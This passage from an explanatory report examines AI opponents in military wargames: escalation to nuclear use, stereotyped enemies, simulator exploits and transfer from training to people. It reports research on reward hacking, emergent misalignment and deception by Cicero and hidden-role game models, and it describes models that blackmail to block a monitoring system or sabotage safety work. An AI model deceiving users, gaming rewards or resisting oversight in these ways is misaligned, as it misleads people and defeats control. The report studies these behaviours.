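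The models were more likely than the experts to have American forces hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let a new AI weapon choose targets automatically. There was little real argument between players in the models' simulated meetings, which Lamparth and colleagues describe as a "farcical harmony". Describing every player as a pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, did not significantly change the outcome.

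Given this last result, adding a profile of Putin may not fix the Arctic AI. If a label as extreme as "sociopath" doesn't change how a model plays, a leader's subtler traits may not either. But Lamparth and colleagues tested only a few older models, and had them play Americans. Their study measured how closely the models resembled a mostly American-minded group of experts, so it gives little evidence of how well they would play China.

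Payne's study tested newer models, and they used nuclear weapons far more often. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played once against itself. Both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced their intentions but were free to act differently.

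At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and at least one threatened a strategic strike on the other's homeland in 76%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when a random "accident" in the simulation made its chosen action more severe. No model picked any of the eight concessions on the list, even when losing. The mildest action they took was to return to the starting line, which they chose 6.9% of the time.

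GPT-5.2 won more often and escalated further when the scenario set a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, and in a typical open-ended game it went no further than nuclear posturing. With a deadline, it won six games out of eight and typically went beyond threatening a strategic strike. Each deadline was part of a particular scenario, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the scenario's story.

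### What made the difference?

The choice of model may explain some of the Arctic AI's restraint. In Rivera and colleagues' three scenarios, GPT-4 never used nuclear weapons and almost never used violence. If GPT-4 was the model in the Arctic game, it might have behaved calmly even without the escalation penalty.

A single game without nuclear threats or nuclear use is also weak evidence that a model is a restrained adversary, especially if the game is short. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models single questions about crises, and the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers. A model that did so in 15% of its decisions, each independent of the last, would get through the Arctic game's five turns without either about 44% of the time. Payne's games averaged 31 decisions between the two players,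 and at the same rate fewer than one in a hundred games of that length would pass without either.

Game length does not fully explain Payne's results. Every model in the benchmark chose actual nuclear use in under 2% of its answers. Even at 2%, 31 independent decisions would lead to nuclear use in about 47% of games, half the rate that Payne found.

Payne's rules probably account for some of the rest. The side that takes the more escalatory action generally gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead wins the game outright, so a player who wants to win has a good reason to escalate. The Arctic prompt discouraged escalation by penalizing Russia for risk. The Arctic game's AI also faced people, who spent much of their time trying to agree with each other, while Payne's models faced other models that were escalating too.

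Changing a model's prompt or settings can make it escalate less. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran the neutral version of Rivera and colleagues' game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. When they told it to think through ways to de-escalate before acting, its average escalation score fell by 57% and it stopped launching nuclear attacks. Asking it to balance its objectives against the risks reduced the score by 28%, and giving it a short summary of research on escalation reduced it by only 8%. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, reduced the score by up to 48%.

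These small changes had large effects, although the results come from ten games per setting with one model. A trainer can use an instruction to calm the simulated enemy, but that does not make it more accurate, and Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether their nations achieved their goals.

Prompts can also backfire. When Lamparth and colleagues told their models that the president's priorities were to protect American lives, limit damage to the fleet and avoid escalation, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on Chinese vessels, perhaps because protecting lives came first on the list. In the nuclear benchmark, adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic strike raised the rate of nuclear choices by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change.

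In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) suspect that escalation depends mostly on the enemy's goals. Their AI players controlled two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute and could write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. At first the players set their own aims and found a way out of the crisis. They did so again after one state, Red, received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game escalated to nuclear use.

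This result comes from only a few runs, but it raises a doubt about one of Wolfe's recommendations. Wolfe wants future versions to start with a clear strategic objective, because some of the Arctic AI's moves, such as proposing a UN conference on the Arctic environment, seemed to lead nowhere. Such an objective might make the AI's Russia more purposeful, but it might also remove much of its restraint.

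Other critics blame the training data. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that the classic works on nuclear strategy focus on threats and resolve, and that much less has been written about accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on it, while they keep their doubts to private meetings that are not in the training data. This is plausible, but bias in the training data alone does not explain why League and Dawson's players kept the peace twice and then stopped.

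The rules of the game cannot explain everything either, since Payne's three models behaved very differently under the same rules. Most likely, models differ in how readily they escalate, and goals, deadlines and scoring can bring out or suppress this tendency. League and Dawson propose a few hundred games with the same model and scenario, varying only the goals and the way players enter their moves. Until someone runs that experiment, trainers cannot predict how changing an adversary's prompt will change its behaviour.

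A model can also give different answers to the same question. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times and shuffled the answer options. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis questions, and for 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two classes that face the same simulated enemy could therefore have very different exercises.

### Mirror-imaging and stereotypes

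People who plan against an enemy often assume either that it reasons as they do, which is called mirror-imaging, or that it always fits a stereotype, such as the reckless dictator. A language model can make either mistake and still produce a fluent, confident explanation for its choice.

The Arctic AI's tidy, calculating Russia looks like mirror-imaging. The designers described a set of institutions weighing up what they stood to lose, and the model played Russia that way. The experts' approval is also partly circular, because recognising the AI's pressure tactics as Russian confirmed that they matched the picture the experts already had. An AI that behaved in a way no Western expert expected might have scored worse, even if the Kremlin would have done the same.

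Stereotyping may explain one of the benchmark's clearest results. Jensen and colleagues changed only the country in each scenario. On average, the models chose nuclear options 31% of the time when playing North Korea, 20% as Pakistan and 10% as the United States. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often as North Korea. The exception, Claude, chose them more often as France or Pakistan than as North Korea.

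These differences may partly reflect real doctrine. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. In a smaller set of answers that Jensen and colleagues read closely, a quarter of those written as China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. But nobody has established the right rate for North Korea, so the benchmark cannot show whether the models' answers reflect accurate knowledge or caricature. The pattern may also not be stable. Elbaum and Panter describe an earlier study, also led by Jensen, in which seven models were most aggressive when answering as the United States or Britain.

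Studies of invented people show a similar problem. Aizaz and Nguyen (2026), in *Analysing LLM Persona Generation and Fairness Interpretation in Polarised Geopolitical Contexts*, had five models create Palestinian and Israeli characters. In wartime settings, the Palestinians were often poor and focused on survival, while the Israelis mostly kept their middle-class lives and professions. Instructions to avoid harmful assumptions changed other details, such as gender and occupation, but often left the economic gap in place. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) cites research that links the flattening of minority views partly to training data skewed towards rich Western countries. These studies concern civilians, but writing "avoid stereotypes" into an enemy commander's prompt may not be enough either.

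Hiding a country's name might help. Rivera and colleagues named their nations after colours, although a model may still recognise a country from its description. Models can also repeat history instead of responding to the game. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened before.

The language of the prompt can also matter. Jensen and colleagues cite a study by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. League and Dawson cite research in *Nature* that found models gave more regime-friendly answers in the languages of countries with strong control of the press. A designer who writes the prompt in Russian to get a more realistic Russian opponent could therefore replace a Western view of the Kremlin with the one the Kremlin promotes.

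Running the game many times does not remove a bias. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a precise but wrong answer. Using several models helps only if they don't share the bias, and the North Korean results suggest they might.

### Who uses them, and how

Armed forces are adopting these tools anyway. On 30 November 2026, Eliahu Niewood, who directs studies and analysis for the Department of the Air Force, said the department planned to use the same AI tools for both the blue and red sides in its wargames. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports that he also hopes to build personas of commanders and operators to capture some of the confusion of war. A year earlier, the service had asked companies for AI agents that could represent "every entity" in a game and play against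 people or each other.

Niewood acknowledged that adversaries "may think differently than we do", which is a good reason to be careful about using one tool for both sides. In one of Payne's scenarios, a crisis over an alliance, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. When GPT-5.2 played Claude in the same scenario, the game passed the threshold for tactical nuclear use and ended after 19 turns. Planners who had tested a cautious blue plan only against another copy of GPT-5.2 would have seen an unusually cautious enemy.

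Supporters of AI adversaries also want to use them for teaching. In *Red Teaming With AI At The Core Of Military Officer Education*, Garinet and Murphy (2026) argue that officers who train against scripted enemies may learn the exercise instead of learning to adapt. Good human red teams need experienced staff, long preparation and constant attention from instructors, so few students face one. AI could give more students a varied, responsive enemy. Garinet and Murphy want it to supplement instructors and standard training, not replace them. They describe what AI could offer but do not report a trial that compares it with human opponents.

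Using a language model to play the enemy may save less work than it seems to. The Arctic game still needed a gamemaster, and Wolfe recommends adding fact checks, a detailed leadership profile and a record of the options the AI rejected, all of which somebody has to write or review. An instructor who runs the same exercise for dozens of classes could reuse that work, but a staff that needs a new enemy for each exercise would save much less.

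Some attachés said that the Arctic AI's quick replies kept them under pressure, which is useful in training. But a real government would take longer to respond because it has to gather reports, settle arguments and get orders to its ships. The exercise's controllers could limit how fast the simulated enemy responds and how much it can do at once, as AlphaStar's developers did with its actions.

Panda and Reddie object more fundamentally to games in which models play every side. They see wargames as a way to study human judgement and think games between models mainly provide evidence about models. League and Dawson reply that AI will increasingly help to make real decisions, so its judgement deserves study too. This dispute matters less when people play one side, as in the Arctic game. Even Panda and Reddie see a use for language models as assistants that help a human red team think through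 the enemy's likely responses.

NATO is building a tool that comes close to playing an enemy government in training exercises. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *AI in Audacious Training* (2026) describes the Opponent Operations Hub, part of the alliance's version of the Maven Smart System, a digital platform for military staff. When trainees act, the hub proposes a response that fits the enemy's overall plan, and exercise staff review it. In a separate trial during the exercise LOYAL LEDA 2026, a small team gave an AI agent the exercise documents and had it generate events for the unscripted phase.

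This arrangement keeps the speed while letting a person catch errors such as a gas deal with the wrong country. The reviewers could still approve an enemy that thinks too much like them. NATO's proposed measures include how fast the system responds, how much work it saves and how often staff can reuse its material. A stereotyped enemy could do well on all of these. Experts will also judge whether the enemy's actions are credible, but they will need to know the real adversary well enough to spot the model's mistakes.

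## What do these opponents learn that nobody asked for?

A program trained to raise a score keeps any behaviour that raises it, even behaviour its designers didn't foresee. Opponents trained this way have bluffed, sent tanks across impassable ground and flown straight at other aircraft, all without being told to. Some of these habits help trainees, while others undermine the training. A language model that learns to mislead players in a game may also mislead people in other work.

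### Why a good poker player has to bluff

Bluffing can follow from a game's payoffs alone. Suppose the pot holds *P* in the last round of a poker hand, and one player bets *B*. The bettor has either a sure winner or a sure loser, and the other player doesn't know which. That player can fold and gain nothing, or call by putting in *B*. Calling a bluff wins *P* + *B*, and calling a winning hand loses *B*.

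If *x* is the share of bets that are bluffs, the caller's average gain from calling is:

*x*(*P* + *B*) − (1 − *x*)*B* = *x*(*P* + 2*B*) − *B*

This is zero, so that the caller does equally well by calling or folding, when:

*x* = *B* / (*P* + 2*B*)

With 100 in the pot and a bet of 100, the caller breaks even when 100/300, or one third, of the bettor's bets are bluffs. The caller should always fold if the bettor bluffs less often than that, and always call if the bettor bluffs more often.

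Suppose the bettor gets a winning hand half the time. A bettor who never bluffs averages 50, because a sensible caller folds to every bet and the bettor wins only the 100 in the pot on each winning hand. A bettor who also bets every losing hand still averages 50, because the caller now calls every bet and the bettor wins 200 half the time and loses 100 the other half. But a bettor who bets every winning hand and half of the losing ones, so that one third of the bets are bluffs, averages 75 whatever the caller does.

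A poker program that maximizes its winnings against a capable opponent will learn to bluff, even if it has never seen an example of lying. But if its practice partner calls every bet, the best plan is never to bluff.

### Poker, Stratego and Diplomacy

Tuomas Sandholm and Noam Brown of Carnegie Mellon University built Libratus, which beat four leading professionals by about $1.8 million in chips over 120,000 hands of two-player poker in January 2017. Libratus learned by playing against itself, without studying human games. Its algorithm repeatedly calculated how much better each alternative action would have done and shifted its play towards the better ones. Sandholm later applied such techniques to military work.

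Their next program, Pluribus, beat professionals at six-player poker. The U.S. Army's *Army game-theory research better allocates military resources, fight cancer* (2019) explains how Pluribus conceals its cards. An opponent would soon notice if Pluribus bet only with the best hand, so it calculates what it would do with every hand it could hold and balances its play across all of them.

DeepMind's DeepNash learned a more elaborate kind of bluff in Stratego, a board game in which players cannot see the ranks of each other's pieces. In one game it chased an opponent's strong piece with a weak scout, as if the scout were its strongest piece. The opponent brought out a spy, the one piece that can ambush the strongest, and the scout captured it.

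These programs deceive only through their moves, but Cicero, which Meta introduced in 2022, also deceives in words. It plays Diplomacy, in which seven powers negotiate in private, make promises that nobody can enforce and then all move at once. In 40 anonymous online games, Cicero scored more than twice the average of its human opponents. Meta described Cicero as largely honest, because its training tied each message to the moves it was planning at the time.

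Peter Park and colleagues disputed this in 2024. In one of their examples, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move against England. It then promised to protect England and told Germany that England believed the promise.

The two sides partly disagree about what honesty requires. A message can match Cicero's plan when it is sent and become false a turn later, when the program finds a better move. Meta's method allows this, although it may look the same as a lie to the betrayed player. The example with England is harder to excuse, because Cicero was telling its two neighbours incompatible things. But a few transcripts are not enough to establish how often this happened.

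For military training, an enemy that bluffs is mostly an advantage, since trainees need practice at judging deceptive evidence.

### Loopholes in the simulator

A program can also exploit the software it trains in. In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, published in 2019, one team of simulated agents hid from another in an arena with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to build shelters, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the walls, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps away. Next, the seekers learned to stand on a box, grip it and move it along with them, which worked because the software let agents push themselves forward even when they were not on the floor. They "surfed" to the shelter and looked in from above. Some hiders removed the ramps from the arena by forcing them through its outer walls.

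Military researchers have met the same problem. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) describes work at the US Army's research laboratory on an "artificial commander". It led a blue force across a wadi, a desert riverbed with only a few crossing points, and fought the red force on the other side. The scenario ran in a modified version of *StarCraft II* and in OpSim, a military simulator. In early experiments, the agent found a fault that let armoured units cross terrain that was meant to be impassable.

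Goecks and colleagues warn that people often find such exploits only after training, when they examine the finished policy closely. The score doesn't reveal them, because a commander that cheats its way across the map looks successful. Trainees who fought it as the enemy might waste troops guarding ground that no real tank could cross. A controller could reject the move as a software flaw, as Langlois-Berthelot and Gaie recommend, but would have to notice it first. The exploits do help engineers see what to repair in the simulator.

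The learned commanders would also sacrifice units for a higher score, which follows from how their rewards were calculated. In the *StarCraft II* version, destroying an enemy unit earned 10 points and losing a friendly one subtracted 10, so a plan that lost two units to destroy three gained 10 points. In OpSim, the agent lost 1 point for each friendly unit destroyed, and 0.01 points at every step for each kilometre between it and its goal. At a distance of 10 kilometres, ten steps of delay lost as many points as a destroyed unit.

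The OpSim commander was careful. It lost an average of 0.4 units per battle and destroyed 8.4 enemy units, while a commander that followed rules written by military experts lost about 4 and destroyed 5.4. It did this by attacking with its most lethal companies and keeping the vulnerable ones out of the fight. But its caution depended on what the scenario rewarded, and a different objective might have made heavy losses worthwhile. Goecks and colleagues found penalties for losses hard to balance against the agent's other goals.

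### Flying at the enemy

Heron Systems' agent, which won all five of its fights against an F-16 pilot in the AlphaDogfight Trials, used a tactic that pilots may not practise. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Round One* (2020), the agent immediately turned towards its enemy, flew straight at it while firing, and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. Aviation Today reported that the agent often got the first shot and scored gun kills from the front at 3,000 feet or less.

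In training contests, US pilots normally have to stay at least 500 feet apart and may not fly directly at each other. According to the Center for Public Integrity, the distance prevents accidents and keeps a pilot who destroys an aircraft at close range from flying into the debris and wrecking their own engine.

The risk of an accident is a reason to ban the tactic in real exercises, but it doesn't make the tactic unrealistic, and trainees can safely practise against it in a simulator. Debris, however, would endanger an attacker in war too. If the simulator leaves debris out, the agent can win with an attack that might destroy both aircraft, and trainees may learn to fear a tactic that a real pilot would avoid.

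An uncrewed enemy might accept the risk of collision, so the tactic could still suit an opponent that represents a cheap drone. Banger, the human pilot, had watched Heron's earlier fights but never fired a shot. A trainee in that position at least learns that an opponent may be more willing to collide than a pilot would be.

### From one task to another

A poker policy receives only cards and bets and returns only folds, calls and raises, so it can't bluff outside poker. Heron's agent is similarly limited to flying. The same language model, however, can write an enemy's threats and answer a customer's question, so training it for one job may change how it does the other.

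Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, show how far such a change can spread. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. In tests, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

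It also gave misaligned answers, meaning harmful or contrary to what its developers intended, in conversations unrelated to code. These included claims that AI should enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology and dangerous advice. On a set of selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, while none of the original GPT-4o's were. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

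Betley and colleagues ran several controls to find out why training on insecure code made a model broadly misaligned. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training a model to stop refusing harmful requests. The control most relevant to training opponents used the same insecure code, but the user had explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a class. That model did not become broadly misaligned either. They suggest that the apparent intent behind the code made the difference.

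The 20% comes from eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, with answers judged by another copy of GPT-4o, so it is not a rate for everyday use. The effect also depends on the training data. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* cites other work in which the effect appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure, and in which a little training on harmless examples afterwards reduced it considerably.

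An opponent trained by reinforcement learning gets a score instead of bad examples, so experiments on reward hacking are a closer comparison. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task, as the hide-and-seek agents did with their boxes. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced the main effect with Llama-3.3-70B, a model anyone can download.

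Their version had 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. A model could get around these by ending the program before the tests ran, or by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected answers. The instructions hinted at these tricks, and the models that learned them ended up cheating almost every time.

Jose and Stastny then measured misalignment on a scale from 0 to 1, averaging ten scores. Eight came from an automated auditor that held long conversations with the model. The other two came from tests of whether the model would use blackmail to stop the introduction of a system that would monitor it, and whether, as a trading assistant, it would frame a human colleague for breaking the law in order to gain influence. The cheating models scored between 0.25 and 0.36, and their misalignment rose at about the same point in training as their cheating. Misalignment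 did not rise this way in models that never learned to cheat.

The effect varies with the task. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 models in three environments, each with a loophole. Larger models behaved better in some environments and exploited the loophole more harmfully in others. The researchers traced the difference partly to the role the instructions gave the model. This is a concern for anyone writing a role for an enemy commander, especially because most standard safety tests did not predict which models would behave harmfully.

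### Asking for the bad behaviour

Developers can sometimes limit the spread by asking for the unwanted behaviour during training, a technique called inoculation prompting. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrate it with a harmless example in *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained a model on maths answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model would pick up both habits. But when the researchers began every training example with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" and removed it after training, the model answered in English and still often used capitals.

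The same method worked on emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues added the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three sets of training data that normally cause it. One contained insecure code, another contained reward hacking, and the third, more surprisingly, contained only eccentric tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The line removed almost all the general misbehaviour, but the models still learned the narrow habit in each dataset.

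Tan and colleagues think the instruction works because a malicious answer is unsurprising from a model told to be malicious, so training on that answer does little to change how the model behaves in general. The wording matters, since a similar instruction that didn't mention the flaws in the code had no effect. Another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) found that an instruction suppresses a behaviour better if it draws that behaviour out more strongly before training. Developers can therefore compare instructions before doing a full training run.

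Both of Tan's demonstrations used fixed examples, but Jose and Stastny found that the technique also works with reinforcement learning. They told some of their models that the only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking was acceptable in this case. These models cheated as much as the others, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. However, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute ran a similar experiment on other models and found no measurable benefit.

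The timing of the message also seems to matter. Jose and Stastny tried to prepare a model in advance by training it on about 56,000 invented documents describing reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even under hostile questioning. But after it learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than the models that had no preparation.

A language model that learns to deceive in a clearly labelled exercise probably resembles the control model that wrote flawed code on request more than the model that slipped flaws into its users' programs. This is reassuring if the label is present throughout training. A general statement in the model's background reading that wargames are only games may offer much less protection.

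Inoculation can also leave the behaviour dormant. Tan and colleagues could still bring out broad misbehaviour in their inoculated models with instructions such as "You write insecure code". *Conditional misalignment* (2026) also warns that common remedies can hide the problem until a particular trigger appears. For a wargame opponent, the trigger might be any request to think like the enemy, which a planning staff could easily make outside an exercise.

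### Do deception games change honesty elsewhere?

Developers who train models to play games of deception have often assumed that the models will deceive only within the game. *Multi-agent KTO* (2025), which describes a model trained for the party game Werewolf, emphasizes that the model's deceptive abilities were developed for games in which deception is an accepted part of play, like bluffing in poker.

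He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, tested whether such training changes a model's honesty outside the game. They used hidden-role games, in which a few players secretly belong to an opposing side. In their version of Werewolf, for example, two werewolves hide among four villagers, who try to identify them and vote them out. They first trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, to copy what stronger models had said and done in games those models won. Qwen3-4B then played three hidden-role games with a reward that depended on whether its side won.

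Its win rate in those games against a larger model, Gemma-3-27B, rose from 57% after the copying stage to 81% after 180 rounds of reinforcement learning. It also deceived differently when it was on the hidden side. It accused players it knew to be innocent in 34% of its speeches, up from 22%, while statements it knew to be false fell from 13% to 8%. Other players can check a false statement of fact against the rules and the record of play, but they can't immediately disprove a suspicion.

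The researchers then gave the model 290 conversations from AI-LieDar, a test in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news, such as a faulty zip on a product it is selling. Another model judged the replies:

| Stage of training | Truthful | Partial lie | Outright falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 15.5% | 22.4% | 62.1% |
| After copying winning players | 26.2% | 27.2% | 46.6% |
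| After 180 rounds of reinforcement learning | 20.8% | 39.1% | 40.1% |
| After 240 rounds | 23.9% | 45.3% | 30.8% |

After learning to win at deception, the model misled people with fewer outright falsehoods and more evasions and omissions, much as accusations had replaced false statements in the games. How often it told the truth did not change significantly. A customer who buys the faulty product because of an evasion is no better off than one who was lied to, and may find the deception harder to prove.

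The copying stage seems to have made the model more truthful, but the games may not be the cause. The model was imitating GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini and Gemma, so it may have picked up some of their general habits. The test also covered only one small model, which had learned to play both sides. An opponent that always plays the enemy would get more practice at deceiving and less at catching deceivers.

Other competitive training has made models less honest within the task they were trained on. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users, with instructions to stay truthful. Harmful content rose in nine of ten comparisons. Disinformation appeared in 1.66% of one model's social media posts before training and in 4.79% after training with one method. The absolute rates were mostly low, and the other model's disinformation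 rate fell from 7.78% to 5.53% with the same method. El and Zou did not test whether the models became less honest in unrelated work.

*Evolving Deception* (2026) comes closer to testing transfer. Its agents drifted towards deception when they evolved only to win, and deceptive strategies carried over to new competitive settings better than honest ones. Honest agents could also win, but they had to argue harder and use tactics specific to each situation. All of these settings were contests, so the result applies more directly to an opponent moved from one wargame to another than to one moved from a wargame to office work.

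### Skill at deceiving and the tendency to deceive

A model may be skilled at deception yet deceive only when a game calls for it, and a model that deceives often may do it badly. Trainers want an opponent that deceives skillfully. Outside the exercise, the danger comes mainly from a model's tendency to deceive, although skill makes any deception more damaging.

Rewarding a model for winning does not reliably teach it to play well. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, rewarded models only for the final result in six hidden-role games and saw unstable progress. In Werewolf, the average reward rose to about 0.88 during training but fell to about 0.38 by the end. Results improved when the researchers rewarded narrower abilities. One model's accuracy at identifying each player's side in Avalon rose from about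 55% to 78%. The experiments measured ability at the games, not honesty outside them.

He and colleagues had more success with rewards for winning, perhaps because their model had first copied good players, but its skill at deceiving was narrow. On the hidden side, over six games, its win rate against Gemma rose from 51.9% to 74.4%. Against Qwen3.8-27B, which it had not trained against, its win rate was 37.5% both before and after training with these rewards. It had apparently learned to fool Gemma specifically, so a trainer could not assume that it would fool people, and no people took part in the study.

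Models can have a strong tendency to deceive without any special training. *Four Bridges* (2026) describes a game in which one player has information that the others lack. Every leading model in the study deceived the other players, at rates that ranged from 6% to 100% and averaged 73%. In one variation, the uninformed players knew that one player was informed but not which one. Deception then fell in six of the eight models but stayed high in Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6.

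*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examined 1,100 games of *Among Us*, in which impostors hide among a spaceship's crew. The models equivocated more than they lied outright, and their deception rarely improved their chances of winning.

Developers can reduce the tendency. *Four Bridges* applied a method that adjusts a model's internal activity toward honesty, and the stronger the adjustment, the less the model deceived. The method came from earlier work in other settings, which suggests that honesty can also carry over from one task to another. Trainers who start with a model treated this way may find their simulated enemy too honest to be useful.

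## Do people train better against artificial opponents?

An opponent that fights or bluffs well is useful in training only if people who practise against it later do better against someone else. Practising against chess computers did improve people's later play against others, though the gain was small. For military training opponents that learn, much of the evidence is testimony or expert opinion about how the opponents behave. The case for realistic human opponents is older and relies heavily on one war.

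### Top Gun and the air war over Vietnam

From October 1967 to October 1968, US Navy pilots shot down nine North Vietnamese MiG fighters and lost six aircraft. The Navy then opened its Fighter Weapons School, known as Top Gun, where crews practised against aircraft that resembled MiGs in size and performance. By mid-1972, more than 200 naval aviators had attended. After the air war resumed in 1972, Navy F-4 squadrons shot down 24 MiGs in 13 months and lost two aircraft. The US Air Force, which had not changed its training in time, shot down 48 and lost 24. Angevine (2020) concludes in *Adapting to Disruption* that training was the key difference.

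Chance alone probably doesn't explain the Navy's improvement. If the two periods had been equally dangerous, six or more of the eight losses would have fallen in the earlier one only about 2% of the time. But the earlier period was unusually bad, and the Navy ordered the review that led to Top Gun because of those poor results. By the end of July 1966, the Navy had shot down nine MiG-17s for three losses, so its ratio might have partly recovered without a new school.

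The Navy also had better missiles. Its latest Sidewinder scored 23 kills in 50 launches, while the Air Force's version scored four in 31. Both services also carried the Sparrow, but two-thirds of Sparrows malfunctioned. The Navy used Sidewinders for 23 of its 24 kills, whereas the Air Force used Sparrows for 30 of its 48. Top Gun instructors had urged their students to avoid the Sparrow, so the school deserves some credit for the Navy's choice of missile, but students could have learned to avoid it without training against a realistic enemy.

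Navy controllers on ships used radar to tell pilots where the MiGs were. After the Air Force introduced a comparable system, Teaball, in late July 1972, its kill ratio rose to almost 4 to 1. It lost only six more aircraft to MiGs from then on, so its ratio earlier that year must have been about 1.4 to 1. Better information seems to have helped a great deal without any change in training.

Air Force and Navy crews also differed in experience. The Air Force would not require a pilot to serve a second tour until every pilot had served one, while Navy crews came back for several cruises. By June 1968, Air Force fighter pilots facing MiGs averaged 240 hours in their type of aircraft, down from more than 500 in 1965.

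Even so, Air Force F-4 crews interviewed after the war said the Navy had succeeded mainly because of its training programme, and they had little motive to flatter a rival service. Naval aviators said that fighting MiGs was "like Top Gun, only these guys weren't half as good".

*Reforming America's Overhyped Airpower*, from the Washington watchdog group POGO, dismisses the school's reputation as hype and says it taught tactics that the Air Force had developed a dozen years earlier. If so, knowing the tactics was not enough, because the Air Force did worse. The difference may have come from practice, or from missiles and radar.

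Kill ratios also depend on what people count. *Why America’s Air-to-Air Kill Ratio Dropped So Much During the Vietnam War* (2025) points out that the famous 8-to-1 ratio from Korea covered only F-86 fighters on combat patrols. The Navy's figures have a similar but smaller problem, since the later ones cover only F-4 squadrons.

*Training for Future Conflicts* (2003), a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, credits combat training centres, such as the Army's National Training Center, with a "measurable order-of-magnitude boost" in competence. These centres create a realistic war, have units fight in it, measure everything, review the results frankly and repeat this for a few weeks. The opposing force is only one part of this method, so it is unclear from this claim how much of the gain comes from the opponent.

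The gain may not last either. The Defense Science Board sketches an illustrative forgetting curve, not a measured one, with a time constant of about three months. If skill fades exponentially at that rate, 37% of the gain remains after three months and about 2% after a year. Some units visited a centre only once every few years, and in the Army, staff turnover was often highest just after a visit.

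### Chess computers as sparring partners

Chess provides better evidence about artificial opponents because players who train with a computer later compete against people. Chess computers went on sale in Western Europe in 1977 but were practically unavailable in the Soviet Union until 1989. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) used this delay as a natural experiment, comparing how much players in the two regions improved. Its data covered more than 20,000 players and 500,000 tournament games.

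In one study, access to chess computers raised a player's Elo rating by about 11 points, enough to increase the expected score against a previously equal opponent from 50% to 51.6%. The effect on people who used a computer was probably larger, because the study counted everyone in a region where computers were on sale. Western players pulled ahead only between 1977 and 1989, and the gap closed once Soviet players had access too. This timing makes it less likely that some other difference between the regions caused the gain.

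The benefit went mainly to players weaker than the best computer available at the time. It was also larger in countries with fewer chess events per player, where human opponents were harder to find. This suggests that artificial opponents help most when people would otherwise get little or no practice, as is common in military training.

The computers were imperfect substitutes for human opponents, however. Gaessler and Piezunka found that players with access to them were less successful at exploiting an opponent's blunders. Early computers seldom made the mistakes that tired or distracted people make, so their users got less practice at exploiting such mistakes.

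### Learning from superhuman Go programs

In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Strong programs became publicly available the following year. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used one such program, KataGo, to grade 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. A move scored lower the more it reduced the player's chance of winning compared with KataGo's choice. The quality of play changed little for the first 66 years, then rose sharply.

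Memorising the programs' moves does not fully explain the rise. Quality also improved among the 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and in moves 21 to 50, by which point 99% of games had departed from every earlier game in the data.

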